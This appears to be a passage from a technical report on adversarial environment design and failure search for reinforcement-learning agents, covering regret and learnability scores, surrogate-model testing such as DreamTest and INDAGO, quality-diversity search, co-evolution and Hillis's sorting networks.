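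Beukman and colleagues built these tasks to contain unavoidable regret, and they say it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason they give is that earlier methods measured regret imprecisely. Better estimates could therefore make the problem more common. ReMiDi also requires knowledge of which situations can arise in which environments, and this knowledge is often unavailable outside small test worlds.

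### Neither too easy nor impossible

A minimal criterion avoids the best possible score altogether. The program keeps an environment if the agent's score falls between two limits:

a ≤ f(x, y) ≤ b

With limits of 0.1 and 0.8, the rule would keep maze C and reject the other two. It takes little computation, but somebody has to choose the limits. Dennis and colleagues criticise POET, a system that evolves environments alongside agents, for relying on a hand-set reward threshold and for wasting computation on environments it then discards. They also describe a maze teacher by Campero and colleagues whose reward depends on whether the agent needs more than a threshold number of steps. The threshold rises steadily during training, so it suits the agent only if the agent improves at about the expected pace.

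As a fitness function, the criterion gives every acceptable environment the same score. This leaves room for variety, but the score doesn't rank acceptable environments or guide the search toward the first one.

Learnability uses the same idea to rank environments. If the agent succeeds in a fraction p of its runs in an environment, the score is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) explains the score as the chance of a successful run to learn from, p, multiplied by the room for improvement, 1 − p. The expected PAIRED estimate for two identical agents had the same form, so in that special case PAIRED would reward learnability.

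Learnability is meant for training and can mislead a tester. In a fourth maze that a perfect agent always solves and this agent never does, the regret would be 1.0 and the learnability 0. A trainer may be right to leave that maze for later, because an agent that never reaches the exit gets no reward to learn from. But a tester who used learnability would miss the agent's worst failure.

Learnability does not solve the T-maze problem either. An agent that guesses at random succeeds half the time, which gives both T-mazes the highest possible learnability score. Rutherford and colleagues limit their method to deterministic worlds where the only outcomes are success and failure, but this doesn't exclude the T-mazes, because their uncertainty comes from what the agent cannot see.

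### Estimates from the agent's own predictions

Many learning agents constantly predict their future return, and two common regret estimates use these predictions instead of a second agent. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) subtracts the agent's prediction at each step from the highest return it has ever had in that environment, then averages the differences over the run. Positive value loss (PVL) averages how much better the run went than the agent predicted at each step, counting steps where it went worse as zero. *TRACED* (2025) lists several other signals researchers have tried, including how uncertain the agent is about its next action.

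Neither estimate is good at finding hard environments. MaxMC needs at least one good run, which is rare in a hard maze. PVL rewards environments where the agent does better than it expected, but in a hard maze the agent usually does worse. Rutherford and colleagues compared both estimates with success rates on 2,500 levels of a robot-navigation task. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success, while PVL correlated only weakly with learnability.

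They also examined the levels that training methods had stored because their estimated regret was high. The agent already succeeded in 84 to 97 per cent of its runs on these levels, and their average learnability was 0.01 or 0.02. Their method, Sampling for Learnability, regularly runs the agent on thousands of random levels and keeps those with the highest learnability, p(1 − p). The agent succeeded in 59 per cent of runs on the levels it selected, and their average learnability was 0.22. In all four test worlds for which the team reports results, agents trained this way did better on the hardest solvable levels than agents trained with the older methods. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* has since adopted the learnability score, citing these findings.

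The drawback is that this score needs many runs. With the default settings, each update of the store simulates 5,000 levels for 2,000 steps each, or ten million steps in total. That is acceptable in a simulator that runs thousands of copies at once on a graphics processor, but not in one that needs a minute per run. Using fewer runs makes the score unreliable. An agent with a true success rate of 0.1 has a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of failing all ten of ten runs, in which case the level's estimated learnability is zero.

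Mead and colleagues proposed a new estimate of regret, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA). Suppose an agent predicts a return of 0.3 at the start of a maze, reaches a junction from which it predicts 0.8, and then wanders off. Ignoring discounting, a return of 0.8 was achievable from the start, so the regret is at least 0.5. This holds only if the maze is deterministic and the predictions are accurate. An agent may be too optimistic about an impossible maze, so MNA gives a score of zero to any maze the agent has never solved.

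They tested the estimate in ordinary mazes and in mazes where the agent has to fetch a key to unlock a door. The training method for MNA, MaxMC and PVL was the same. It generated random mazes and replayed those with the highest scores. The table gives the average share of runs in which the trained agents solved the test mazes.

| How the program chose training mazes | Ordinary mazes | Key-and-door mazes |
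|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Replay with PVL | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Replay with MaxMC | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Replay with MNA | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Sampling for Learnability | 0.88 | 0.68 |

In the key-and-door mazes, the two older estimates were worse than no estimate. Most random mazes there can be solved without the key, so a score that favours easy mazes leaves out the skill the test requires. The older estimates did better with ACCEL, which also mutates the stored mazes. MaxMC reached 0.72 and PVL 0.45, compared with 0.90 for MNA.

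In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to storage places, however, MaxMC beat MNA under both replay methods. One unreachable box makes a whole puzzle impossible, so most random puzzles can't be solved, and Mead and colleagues suspect that many of the rest are already hard. A score that favours easier puzzles may then have an advantage. Agents trained with Sampling for Learnability had an average solve rate of about 2 per cent on the twenty test puzzles, against about 36 per cent for agents trained by replay with MaxMC. The ranking of the scores seems to depend on how many random environments are impossible and how many are trivial, so it is worth checking both before choosing a score.

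In the key-and-door mazes, training on one graphics processor took about 7 hours with replay, 11 with Sampling for Learnability and 23.5 with PAIRED.

### Limits on what the designer may build

A solvability check rejects impossible environments before the program scores them. In a single-agent maze, an ordinary path-finding program can do this exactly. Rutherford and colleagues scored robot-navigation levels by the agent's failure rate, 1 − p, and sampled only levels with a path to the goal. The resulting agents did about as well as those trained on learnability. Without the check, the same score favoured impossible levels, so the agents did poorly.

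In a world like this, a perfect agent succeeds on every solvable level, so an agent's regret on those levels is its failure rate. A designer that can check exactly whether a level is solvable can therefore look for solvable levels with the lowest return, and needs no second agent. But a check may not be exact. For levels with four robots, Rutherford and colleagues checked that each robot had a path of its own, which does not show that the four can get past one another.

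Without an exact check, a program can treat a level as impossible if the agent has never solved it, as Mead and colleagues do. This is reasonable for training, but it throws out the fourth maze along with maze A. A tester could instead run several other agents and keep any environment that at least one of them passes.

An edit budget limits how much the designer may change. The torque cap on the hopping robot was one, and Rutherford and colleagues allow walls on at most 60 per cent of a navigation map. Budgets are easy to enforce and keep environments closer to the original, but they do not ensure that an environment can be solved, since a single wall in the only doorway blocks the route through a maze. The hopping robot also shows that the size of the budget matters, though PAIRED kept that task feasible without a carefully tuned cap.

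To discourage implausible worlds, a designer's fitness can include a penalty:

fitness = regret(x, y) − λ × D(y)

D(y) measures how far environment y is from what would normally occur, and λ sets the weight given to that distance. Mead and colleagues used a penalty of this kind to discourage a designer network, during training, from straying too far from a fixed mix of tiles: 48.5 per cent walls, 48.5 per cent empty floor, and 1 per cent each for the goal, the key and the door. They wanted to keep the designer exploring, but a tester could use the same form to penalise a road scene that combines snow with a summer temperature.

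If λ is too small, the search returns absurd worlds, and if it is too large, the search returns ordinary ones and misses rare failures. The penalty also depends on a good description of what is normal. For example, a penalty based only on the mix of tiles would accept a maze with the right mix in an arrangement that nobody would build. Beukman and colleagues discuss work by Garcin and colleagues, who guide the designer with a small sample of the environments that matter in practice.

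### Steering the agent towards the designer's goal

Some designers are rewarded when the agent takes a particular action, rather than when it fails or learns. Sipper's lamps, which led his robot to a chosen spot, were an early example. The 100-point penalty for each lamp discouraged extra changes to the environment.

Yu and Ho (2022), in *Environment Design for Biased Decision Makers*, study this problem with agents that plan badly in the way people do. The designer and the agent have separate rewards. A website that offers badges wants more ratings, for example, while its users want badges. The designer cannot act in the environment itself but can change the agent's reward for an action a in a state s by an amount c(s, a), at a cost equal to the size of the change. It then solves

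maximise Σ pₜ(s) · R(s, π(s, t)), subject to Σ |c(s, a)| ≤ B.

Here pₜ(s) is the chance that the agent is in state s at time t, π(s, t) is the action it takes there, R is the designer's own reward, and B is the edit budget. The agent chooses π for its own benefit, given the changed rewards. The designer moves first, so it has to predict the agent's response. Their goals may partly overlap, as when an assistant reminds people of their own plan to spend less time on social media.

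To predict the agent's response, the designer needs a model of how the agent values the future. A standard agent multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ. A short-sighted agent discounts the same way up to a horizon and ignores everything beyond it. An agent with present bias divides the reward by 1 + kt. With k = 1 and time in days, this agent prefers 11 dollars in 101 days to 10 dollars in 100 days, because 11/102 is more than 10/101. Once the hundred days have passed, it prefers 10 dollars now to 11 tomorrow, because 11/2 is less than 10.

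Yu and Ho prove that a designer who treats a short-sighted agent as a standard one may get an arbitrarily small fraction of the reward that the correct model would bring. This could happen, for example, if the designer spends the whole budget on a prize beyond the agent's horizon and the agent never turns towards it.

Finding the best edits is generally NP-hard even with the correct model, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Each set of edits changes the agent's plan, so the designer must solve one optimisation problem inside another. Yu and Ho replace the agent's deterministic choices with probabilities that shift smoothly as the rewards change, then improve the edits by following a gradient.

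The designer can also use nudges, which are payments at the moment of choice. If an agent values its preferred action at 5 and the designer's at 4, a nudge of 1 makes it indifferent, and slightly more makes it choose the designer's action. The designer can calculate these payments in advance. If the designer only has to stay within budget on average, choosing the nudges becomes a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. In an experiment with 300 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, edits calculated by these methods changed people's decisions and improved the total payoff.

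## Finding and checking failures in large environment spaces

The search that produced the gopher traps can also look for failures of a trained neural network in a realistic simulator, but this is harder because no formula gives the chance of failure, one run may take tens of seconds, and a second run in the same environment may end differently.

Testing in random environments is simpler, but it works badly when failures are rare. An agent that fails once in 10,000 runs has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random tests. Uesato and colleagues argue in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) that standard tests can therefore create a false sense of safety. Not every study compares its search with random sampling at the same number of runs.

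### Encoding a realistic environment

The simplest genome is a list of settings, which a tester can read to see what the agent faced. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used such lists to test three trained agents. A parking scene takes 24 numbers, which give the target slot, the car's starting position and heading, and the occupied slots. A track for a small self-driving car in the DonkeyCar simulator has twelve elements, each with a command, such as a turn, and a value. For a humanoid robot that has to stay upright, 47 numbers describe the initial state of its joints.

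A list of settings works less well for a layout drawn pixel by pixel. A 64 × 64 picture of a race track has 4,096 pixels, and randomly changing a few of them is more likely to damage the road than to add a bend. In *Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Everett, Cobb and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by training a generative model, called a variational autoencoder, on example worlds from a handwritten program. One half of this neural network compresses a world into a few numbers, and the other half turns numbers back into a world. Their designer, the World Agent, uses only the second half and searches over the numbers. In the full manuscript, the training set has 10,000 worlds, and ten numbers describe each one.

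The World Agent mainly searches with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method for lists of real numbers. In each generation, it samples 21 candidates from a distribution, then moves and reshapes the distribution towards the ones that scored best. Everett and colleagues tried it on an agent that races around a track and on a group of four agents that harvest apples. The racing agent's reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.87 over 1,000 random tracks, but the search found a track with many sharp corners where it was 0.13. In the harvesting game, apples grow back faster when others are nearby. The search found a layout with scattered apples where the group's reward was 0.05, compared with an average of 0.61.

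As with the gopher traps, these figures compare the best world found by a search with an average random world, so they do not show that the search beat random sampling. Everett and colleagues also plot the rewards on all the racing tracks that each method tried, and the evolutionary search clearly tried more tracks where the agent scored poorly. But they do not say whether the methods had equal budgets. The racing agent crashed in 11 per cent of its runs on random tracks, so crashes were easy to find without the search, but the search found a track where the agent crashed consistently.

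A learned model mostly produces worlds that resemble its training examples. This keeps the search away from absurd layouts, but also from failures that the examples don't cover. Everett and colleagues narrowed the range further by replacing every track from the model with the most similar track from the handwritten generator, to guarantee a valid road. If the replacements came from the 10,000 training tracks, the search could only return one of those, and a tester with a fast simulator could have tried them all.

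In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues searched over the structure of first-person 3D mazes. Agents had recently reached human-level average performance on this task, but the search found mazes where they failed to reach the goal. Some of these mazes were surprisingly simple, which makes the failures more informative because the difficulty of the maze doesn't explain them. The workshop abstract compares performance on these mazes with average performance, which shows that a good average can hide severe failures, but not that the search found them faster than random sampling would have.

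### How many runs each environment needs

Suppose an agent fails in 10 per cent of its runs whatever the environment. A tester runs it five times in each of 1,000 environments and reports those where it failed at least three times. The chance of this in any one environment is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086.

About nine of the 1,000 environments will therefore produce at least three failures in five runs by chance, although all are equally hard. With a single run in each, about 100 would look like failures. With five runs in each of 20,000 environments, the number that one of Sipper's searches examined, about 171 would produce at least three failures by chance.

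A genetic algorithm makes the problem worse because it breeds from the environments with the highest scores, including those where the agent was just unlucky. The best fitness in a noisy search is therefore usually too high. The remedy is to rerun the environments it finds with fresh seeds (the numbers that determine a simulator's random events) and report the failure rate from only the new runs, because the search selected these environments for the agent's bad results in the original ones. Using one fixed seed throughout the search makes the scores repeatable, but it may produce environments that defeat the agent only with that seed.

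Giving every environment the same number of runs is also wasteful. Suppose 10 of 1,000 environments are truly hard, with a failure rate of 90 per cent, and the other 990 have a rate of 10 per cent. The tester could run every environment five times and keep those with at least three failures. Or the tester could run every environment once, rerun each failure ten times, and keep those with at least seven failures in the reruns.

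| | Five runs everywhere | One run, then ten reruns of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| Total runs | 5,000 | about 2,080 |
| Hard environments kept | 9.9 of 10 | 8.9 of 10 |
| Ordinary environments kept by mistake | 8.5 | about 0.001 |

If a tester runs every environment five times, nearly half of the reported failures are false. The two-stage plan removes almost all of these with less than half the simulation, but it misses one more hard environment. It suits a tester looking for environments where the agent almost always fails. It would miss most environments where the agent fails about half the time, because the agent passes the first run in half of them and fails fewer than seven runs in ten in most of the rest.

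Everett and colleagues averaged eight runs per world, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the low reward on their worst race track. If the agent crashed in all eight runs there, the ordinary crash rate of 11 per cent would produce that result only about twice in 100 million tries. The exact reward of 0.13 is less certain because it is the lowest of many averages, and new runs would probably give a somewhat higher figure.

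### Predicting failures before running the simulator

*Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* presents INDAGO, a tool that trains a classifier to predict an agent's failures. The classifier stands in for the simulator and takes less computation to run. INDAGO trains it on the agent's training log, which is already available and includes failures from when the agent was weaker. Uesato and colleagues had earlier used an agent's training history to predict its failures.

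INDAGO's classifier learns only from each environment's settings and whether the agent passed. Xu and colleagues also use the log's step-by-step records. Their surrogate, DreamTest, is a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next in an episode. It predicts the agent's next action and observation, the chance that the episode ends, and the chance that it ends in failure. Given a new environment, it plays out several simulated episodes without using the simulator or the agent. The score of one such episode is

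Σₜ (chance of ending at step t) × (chance of failure if it ends there),

and the environment's score is the average over all its episodes. Suppose an episode has a 30 per cent chance of ending at step 10, where the predicted chance of failure is 0.9, and otherwise ends at step 20, where the predicted chance is 0.1. Its score is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34.

In their main experiment, Xu and colleagues had each method propose 50 environments, ran each one once in the simulator, and counted the failures that were not already in the log. They repeated this ten times. The surrogate columns in the table show the best result from any combination of surrogate and search method, where each surrogate averages ten separately trained models. The random column is 50 times the finished agent's failure rate on logged environments, which was 1.4 per cent for parking, 6.6 per cent for the humanoid and 12.8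 per cent for DonkeyCar.

| Agent | Random sampling (expected) | Best earlier surrogate | DreamTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 0.7 | 11.2 | 14.5 |
| Humanoid | 3.3 | 17.6 | 21.5 |
| DonkeyCar | 6.4 | 6.8 | 12.2 |

For parking, Xu and colleagues report that random sampling found 0.5 new failures, close to the expected 0.7. DreamTest found 29 times as many with the same number of simulator runs. On DonkeyCar, where failures are common, DreamTest found about twice as many as expected from random sampling, while the best earlier surrogate barely improved on chance. On the humanoid, DreamTest's results did not differ statistically significantly from those of the earlier surrogates.

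Every method got the same number of simulator runs, but the surrogates also learned from thousands of logged episodes. That is reasonable if the tester already has such a log. Someone testing another company's agent may not, and would then have to run those episodes first.

The genetic algorithm was not always the best way to use the surrogate. One alternative, ranking, scores 3,000 random environments and sends the 50 highest to the simulator. In the parking task, DreamTest found 6.6 new failures with ranking, 10.1 with a genetic algorithm and 14.5 with hill climbing. On DonkeyCar, it found 12.2 with ranking, 4.7 with hill climbing and 3.8 with the genetic algorithm, which is fewer than random sampling should have found. Xu and colleagues explain that the genetic algorithm and the hill climber both started from logged failures and used much of their budget finding them again. Changing known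 failures step by step seems to help mainly when failures are rare.

Fifty runs are very few for a search without a surrogate. MDPFuzz, which runs every candidate in the simulator, found 0.5 new failures in the parking task, no more than random sampling did.

The log is also a poor record of how the finished agent behaves. Xu and colleagues reran most of the logged environments after training ended. The percentages below are rough calculations from their counts.

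| Agent | Logged failures that failed again | Logged successes that failed on the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Parking | 40% | 0.5% |
| Humanoid | 41% | 4% |
| DonkeyCar | 62% | 6% |

About six in ten of the logged parking and humanoid failures did not recur on a rerun. Later training and chance both contribute to this, and a single rerun cannot separate their effects. In the parking task, 71 failures became successes and only 20 successes became failures, which is consistent with the agent having improved. In the humanoid task, 439 failures became successes and 406 successes became failures, which suggests either chance or an agent that improved in some environments and got worse in others.

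Environments logged as failures were still far more likely to fail on the rerun than those logged as successes, so they are a sensible place to start a search. But logged successes are much more numerous, so even a low failure rate among them produces many failures. A tester who replayed only the logged failures would have missed more than half of the humanoid failures on the rerun, which came from environments logged as successes.

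### One worst case or a varied collection

Xu and colleagues count an environment as new if, after rounding to four decimal places, it differs from every logged failure in at least one number. A search could therefore find 14 new failures that are all slight variations of one blocked parking slot. One failure is enough to disprove a claim that the agent is safe, but an engineer who wants to fix the agent needs failures with different causes.

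Quality-diversity search looks for a collection of candidates that all have high fitness but differ from one another in ways the user has chosen. Its best-known algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. The user chooses one or more features, such as the number of bends in a road, and divides their range into bins. The program creates some random environments, runs the agent in each, and puts each environment in the bin that matches its features. If the bin is occupied, the program keeps only the environment with the higher fitness. It then picks an occupied bin at random, mutates the environment inside, tests the result, and puts it in the matching bin under the same rule. It repeats this until it reaches a set limit.

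In the six-cell corridors from the introduction, a lone obstacle adds 0.1 to the failure rate, an adjacent pair adds 0.3 and three in a row add 0.6. The initial population was 010000, 010010, 001100 and 100110. If the feature is the number of obstacles, 010010 and 001100 belong in the same bin, and the program keeps 001100 because its failure rate is higher (0.3 against 0.2). Next, the program selects 001100 and mutates its fifth cell. The result, 001110, has three obstacles and a failure rate of 0.6, so it replaces 100110, which has a failure rate of 0.4. If the program then adds an obstacle to the first cell of 001110, the new corridor, 101110, fills the empty bin for four obstacles.

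| Obstacles | Corridor kept | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 010000 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 001100 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 001110 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 101110 | 0.7 |

In MAP-Elites, the impassable corridor 111111 can occupy only the bin for six obstacles, so the tester can still see from the other bins that two obstacles are worse when they are adjacent. But the map depends on which features define the bins. If the agent's real weakness were obstacles near the exit, bins based on the number of obstacles would not reveal it. Noise is a particular problem because an environment with a lucky high score stays in its bin until another gets a higher one. The program should therefore rerun the environments it keeps and lower their scores if necessary.

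Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, looked for varied failures without a grid. Their tool, INDAGO-Nexus, keeps INDAGO's search for environments where the surrogate predicts failure and adds a second objective, which rewards settings unlike those of the environments already chosen. Usually no candidate is best on both objectives, so the program keeps those that no other candidate beats on both. From these it selects either the one with the highest predicted chance of failure or the one with the best compromise between the two.

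They then grouped the failures by what the agent did, such as the path of the car or the height of the falling robot, and counted each group as one type. Over 50 repetitions, INDAGO-Nexus found a median of 7 types of parking failure, compared with 5 for INDAGO. For the driving agent it found 5.5 compared with 3, and for the humanoid each tool found 1. The extra variety in the parking task came with fewer failures in total, 10 compared with 14.5 for INDAGO.

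The driving results also suggest that picking the best compromise matters less than one might expect. In one version of the search, picking the best compromise produced a median of 30 failures of 5 types. Picking the candidate most likely to fail produced 50 failures of 6 types, though it took more than twice as long to find the first failure.

Bartlett and colleagues compared their tool with INDAGO but not with random sampling. Xu and colleagues later ran Bartlett's tool on their parking agent with the usual 50 simulator runs, and it found 5.7 new failures on average, compared with 0.5 for random sampling. The number of failure types is less reliable than the number of failures, because it depends on how finely the program groups them. Xu and colleagues therefore tried dividing the failures into 2 to 40 groups, and DreamTest's failures covered the most groups at almost every setting.

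### Whether other agents fail in the same environments

If an environment that defeats one agent also defeats others, testers can build a shared set of hard cases. Ruderman and colleagues found that the failures in their mazes transferred between agents, including agents with very different neural networks.

Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues (2018), in *Deceptive Games*, found more variation. They designed game levels by hand to mislead game-playing programs and ran 36 agents from a competition ten times on each of 11 levels. Many of these agents plan by simulating possible moves, so they did not necessarily learn from experience as the maze agents had. In the game SisterSaviour, an agent gets two points for killing a hostage and one for rescuing a hostage. Only an agent that rescues all three hostages can defeat the enemies, which are worth 14 points each. An agent counted as successful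 if it reached a score that required the better plan.

Almost all runs failed on some levels. Only 14 of 360 runs succeeded in SisterSaviour, and only 4 in the first level of DeceptiZelda, where the larger reward lies behind dangerous enemies. Other levels were much harder for some agents than for others. The best agent overall, IceLab, succeeded in only 2 of 10 runs of Butterflies, which rewards patience, while a simple greedy search that ranked 33rd succeeded in 9. In WaferThinMints, food earns points until the tenth piece kills the player. On the level with no exit, most agents stopped in time and 235 of 360 runs succeeded, but two otherwise capable agents each failed all ten of their runs. Anderson and colleagues suspect that they had formed a general rule that food is good.

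In these results, an agent that missed the required score may have played badly rather than fallen for the trick. The figures for one game, Invest, are also inconsistent. One agent has no successes in its first ten runs but 16 in a later total of twenty, when at most ten were possible. The general pattern does not depend on Invest, however, and no agent succeeded on every level.

The two studies are compatible if agents with similar training tend to share weaknesses, while agents that choose their moves in different ways do not. Neither study tested this explanation directly. Anderson and colleagues suggest using a genetic algorithm to create games that separate existing agents as clearly as possible. The fitness function would reward environments that defeat some agents but not others.

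When Xu and colleagues more recently reran failures logged during training, between 40 and 62 per cent recurred with the finished agent. Old failures are therefore useful tests for a new version of the same agent, but they cannot replace a new search. To measure transfer to an unrelated agent, a tester should run it on the environments where the first agent failed and on an equal number of random ones. A failure rate of 60 per cent in the first set is little evidence of transfer if the second agent also fails in 60 per cent of the random environments.

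### What a found failure says about everyday use

Reproducing a failure on fresh seeds proves that it exists in the simulator, but not that a better agent would have succeeded, which regret is meant to estimate, or that the same failure would happen outside the simulator.

It also does not show how often the agent would fail in use. DreamTest found 21.5 new failures in 50 humanoid tests, or 43 per cent, but the same agent failed in only 6.6 per cent of the logged environments. The higher figure mostly measures how well the search finds failures.

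The failure rate in use is an average over all environments, weighted by how often each one occurs:

failure rate = Σ p(y) × (failure rate in y)

Here p(y) is the probability of meeting environment y. Suppose the agent crashes 90 per cent of the time on one kind of road, but only one road in a million is of that kind. Those roads account for about one crash per million trips. If the agent also crashes 1 per cent of the time on ordinary roads, these account for about 10,000. Fixing only the rare failure would hardly change the total. The rare failure may still deserve attention if its consequences are much worse.

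A search can estimate this average if it draws environments with known probabilities q(y), because the tester can then weight each result by p(y)/q(y). A genetic algorithm doesn't normally provide these probabilities, since each generation depends on the scores of the last. The simplest solution is to test the agent on a separate random sample of environments as they occur in use. If the agent completes n such runs without a failure, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million.

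## How designer and agent adapt to each other

The search for failures and the retraining that follows can run as one continuous process of co-evolution. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts a process as co-evolution only if both sides change and each influences how the other changes next. A designer that makes its mazes longer on a fixed timetable isn't co-evolving with the agent, because nothing the agent does affects it. In some of the recent systems the paper surveys, one language model writes prompts meant to make another misbehave, and the other learns to refuse them. In others, a program generates tasks and adjusts their difficulty according to how often the agent solves them.

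### The loop and its settings

Most of these systems run some version of the following loop.

```
create a population of agents and a population of environments
repeat until the computing budget runs out:
    choose which agents meet which environments
    run each chosen pair and record f(x, y)
    combine each agent's results into its fitness
    combine each environment's results into its fitness
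    select, recombine and mutate the agents
    select, recombine and mutate the environments
```

Here the agents and environments change at the same time, so each side responds to opponents that are replaced in the same step. If the two sides take turns, the program updates the agents, runs the new agents in the existing environments, and then updates the environments. The designer always responds to the current agents, but each generation needs two rounds of simulation instead of one. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues, 2020) gives pseudocode for a turn-taking version in which computer attacks evolve first and defences then evolve in response.

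A side can also consist of a single candidate. Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, evolved simulated predator and prey robots, and two of their methods keep one parent robot per side. In each generation the program makes 40 slightly altered copies of the parent, tests each copy against 10 opponents, and shifts the parent toward the better copies. A population takes more computation but can hold several answers at once. At the fork described in the introduction, the only equilibrium is for each side to toss a coin. A population can represent that by having half its pits on the left and half on the right, which a single environment with one fixed pit cannot do.

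The amount of computation depends largely on which agents are tested in which environments. With 100 agents and 100 environments, testing every agent in every environment takes 10,000 runs per generation, or about a week on one machine if each run takes a minute. Pairing each agent with one environment takes 100 runs, but then an agent's score depends heavily on which environment it gets. A common compromise is to place both populations on a grid and test each agent only in nearby environments. On a 10 × 10 grid whose edges wrap round, testing each agent in the environments in its own cell and the eight surrounding cells takes nine runs per agent, or 900 in total.

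The program then has to combine several results into one fitness score. This is usually the average, which can rank agents differently from their worst result, as these success rates show.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | **0.63** | 0.1 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.53 | **0.5** |

Agent A has the better average. But agents fail most often in environment 3, so a designer rewarded for their failures will produce more environments like it. If all three environments in the next generation resemble environment 3, A's average drops to 0.1 and B's is 0.5, which puts B ahead even though neither agent has changed.

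Worst-case scoring would have picked B from the start, but it is very sensitive to chance. If an agent passes 90 per cent of its runs in every environment and is run once in each of ten, it has a 65 per cent chance of failing at least once, and one failure is enough to make its worst result a failure. Of the 21 earlier studies that O'Reilly and colleagues tabulate, 12 score candidates by their average outcome and only one by the worst case. The most common testing arrangement, used in eight of the studies, is to run each candidate against a subset of its opponents.

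The last setting is how fast each side may change. A designer can go through hundreds of generations in the time a neural network needs to learn one new skill. At that pace, the agent trains on environments that disappear before it has learned anything from them. If the agent trains almost to its best response before every change, the designer gets accurate information but has to wait for a full training run each time. O'Reilly and colleagues deliberately give attackers more evolution than defenders in their pseudocode, because attackers on real networks can also adapt more than defenders do. They caution that earlier research found moderate variation in the environment between generations to be enough to produce robust solutions.

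### Hillis's sorting networks

*Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990) describes the best-known early experiment of this kind, a search for short versions of the sorting networks mentioned in the introduction. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparators, each of which swaps the numbers in two positions if they are in the wrong order. Four numbers need five comparators, for example on positions 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 1 and 3, 2 and 4, and finally 2 and 3. Given 4 2 3 1, this network produces 2 4 3 1, then 2 4 1 3, 1 4 2 3, 1 3 2 4 and 1 2 3 4.

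A network that sorts every sequence of zeros and ones also sorts every other sequence, so a four-number network needs only 16 tests. Without its last comparator, the network above still passes 12 of them. It fails only when each of the first two comparisons involves one 0 and one 1.

Hillis worked on networks that sort 16 numbers. In 1962 Bose and Nelson had published a method that needed 65 comparators and conjectured that no network could use fewer. Others found networks with 63 in 1964 and 62 in 1969, and later in 1969 Green found one with 60. It is still the smallest known, though nobody has proved that a smaller one is impossible.

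The genome had sixty sites, and each site held two comparators, one on each of a pair of chromosomes. If the two were identical, the network contained that comparator once, and if they differed, it contained both. Networks could therefore have between 60 and 120 comparators. Hillis chose this scheme because it is often easier to shorten a slightly long network that works than to repair a short one that doesn't. Most of the best networks known at the time began with the same 32 comparators, so he put these into every genome and filled the other 28 sites at random. The first networks therefore had close to 88 comparators.

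At first he evolved the networks alone, scoring each by the share of a random sample of inputs that it sorted correctly. The score did not depend on length. Networks became shorter because a parent passes on only one comparator from each site, so the offspring of a parent with many unequal pairs tended to lack a comparator they needed. The better half of the population bred, and about one site in a thousand mutated per generation. The 65,536 networks lived on a square grid with wrapped edges. Each mated with a near neighbour, and their offspring replaced them.

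One good network, or a few equally good ones, usually appeared early and spread. If there were several, each took over its own area of the grid, separated by strips where crosses between them did not work. Progress then usually stopped. The best network from these runs had 65 comparators, no better than the 1962 method.

Hillis then let the tests evolve too. He called the networks hosts and the tests parasites. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 inputs that shared a grid location with one network. The network's fitness depended on how many of these inputs it sorted, and the parasite's fitness was the number the network failed to sort. In this report's terms, the network is the agent, the test set is the environment, and the designer is rewarded for minimizing the agent's return. Minimizing return is safe here because every input can be sorted, so the designer cannot create an impossible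 environment.

| 16-number network | Comparators |
|---|---|
| Bose and Nelson, 1962 | 65 |
| Batcher, and Floyd and Knuth, 1964 | 63 |
| Shapiro, 1969 | 62 |
| Green, 1969 | 60 |
| Hillis, evolved without parasites | 65 |
| Hillis, evolved with parasites | 61 |

Hillis attributed the improvement to two effects. First, parasites keep the population from settling on a local optimum, which happens often in this task. *Enhanced Optimization with Composite Objectives and Novelty Selection* (2018) explains that improving a sorting network may require first making it longer or letting it sort fewer inputs correctly.

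Suppose most networks in one area fail on 1 per cent of all inputs, type P, and a few others fail on a different 3 per cent, type Q. On random tests the common networks score 99 per cent and the rare ones 97 per cent, so the rare ones die out. If the tests evolve too, they fill up with type P inputs, because most of the nearby networks fail on those. The rare networks pass these tests and breed, and some of their offspring with the common networks may sort both types. The process can also go wrong if the population just alternates between failing on P and failing on Q.

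The second effect is more efficient testing. After the first few generations, almost every network sorted almost every random input, so most random tests did not help to tell good networks from bad ones. A network that fails on 65 of the 65,536 sequences of zeros and ones has only about a 1.5 per cent chance of failing any of 15 random tests. If its parasite has collected the right inputs, 15 tests are enough to expose the fault. Testing every network in the population on every sequence would take about 4.3 billion tests per generation, while giving each network 15 tests takes about a million.

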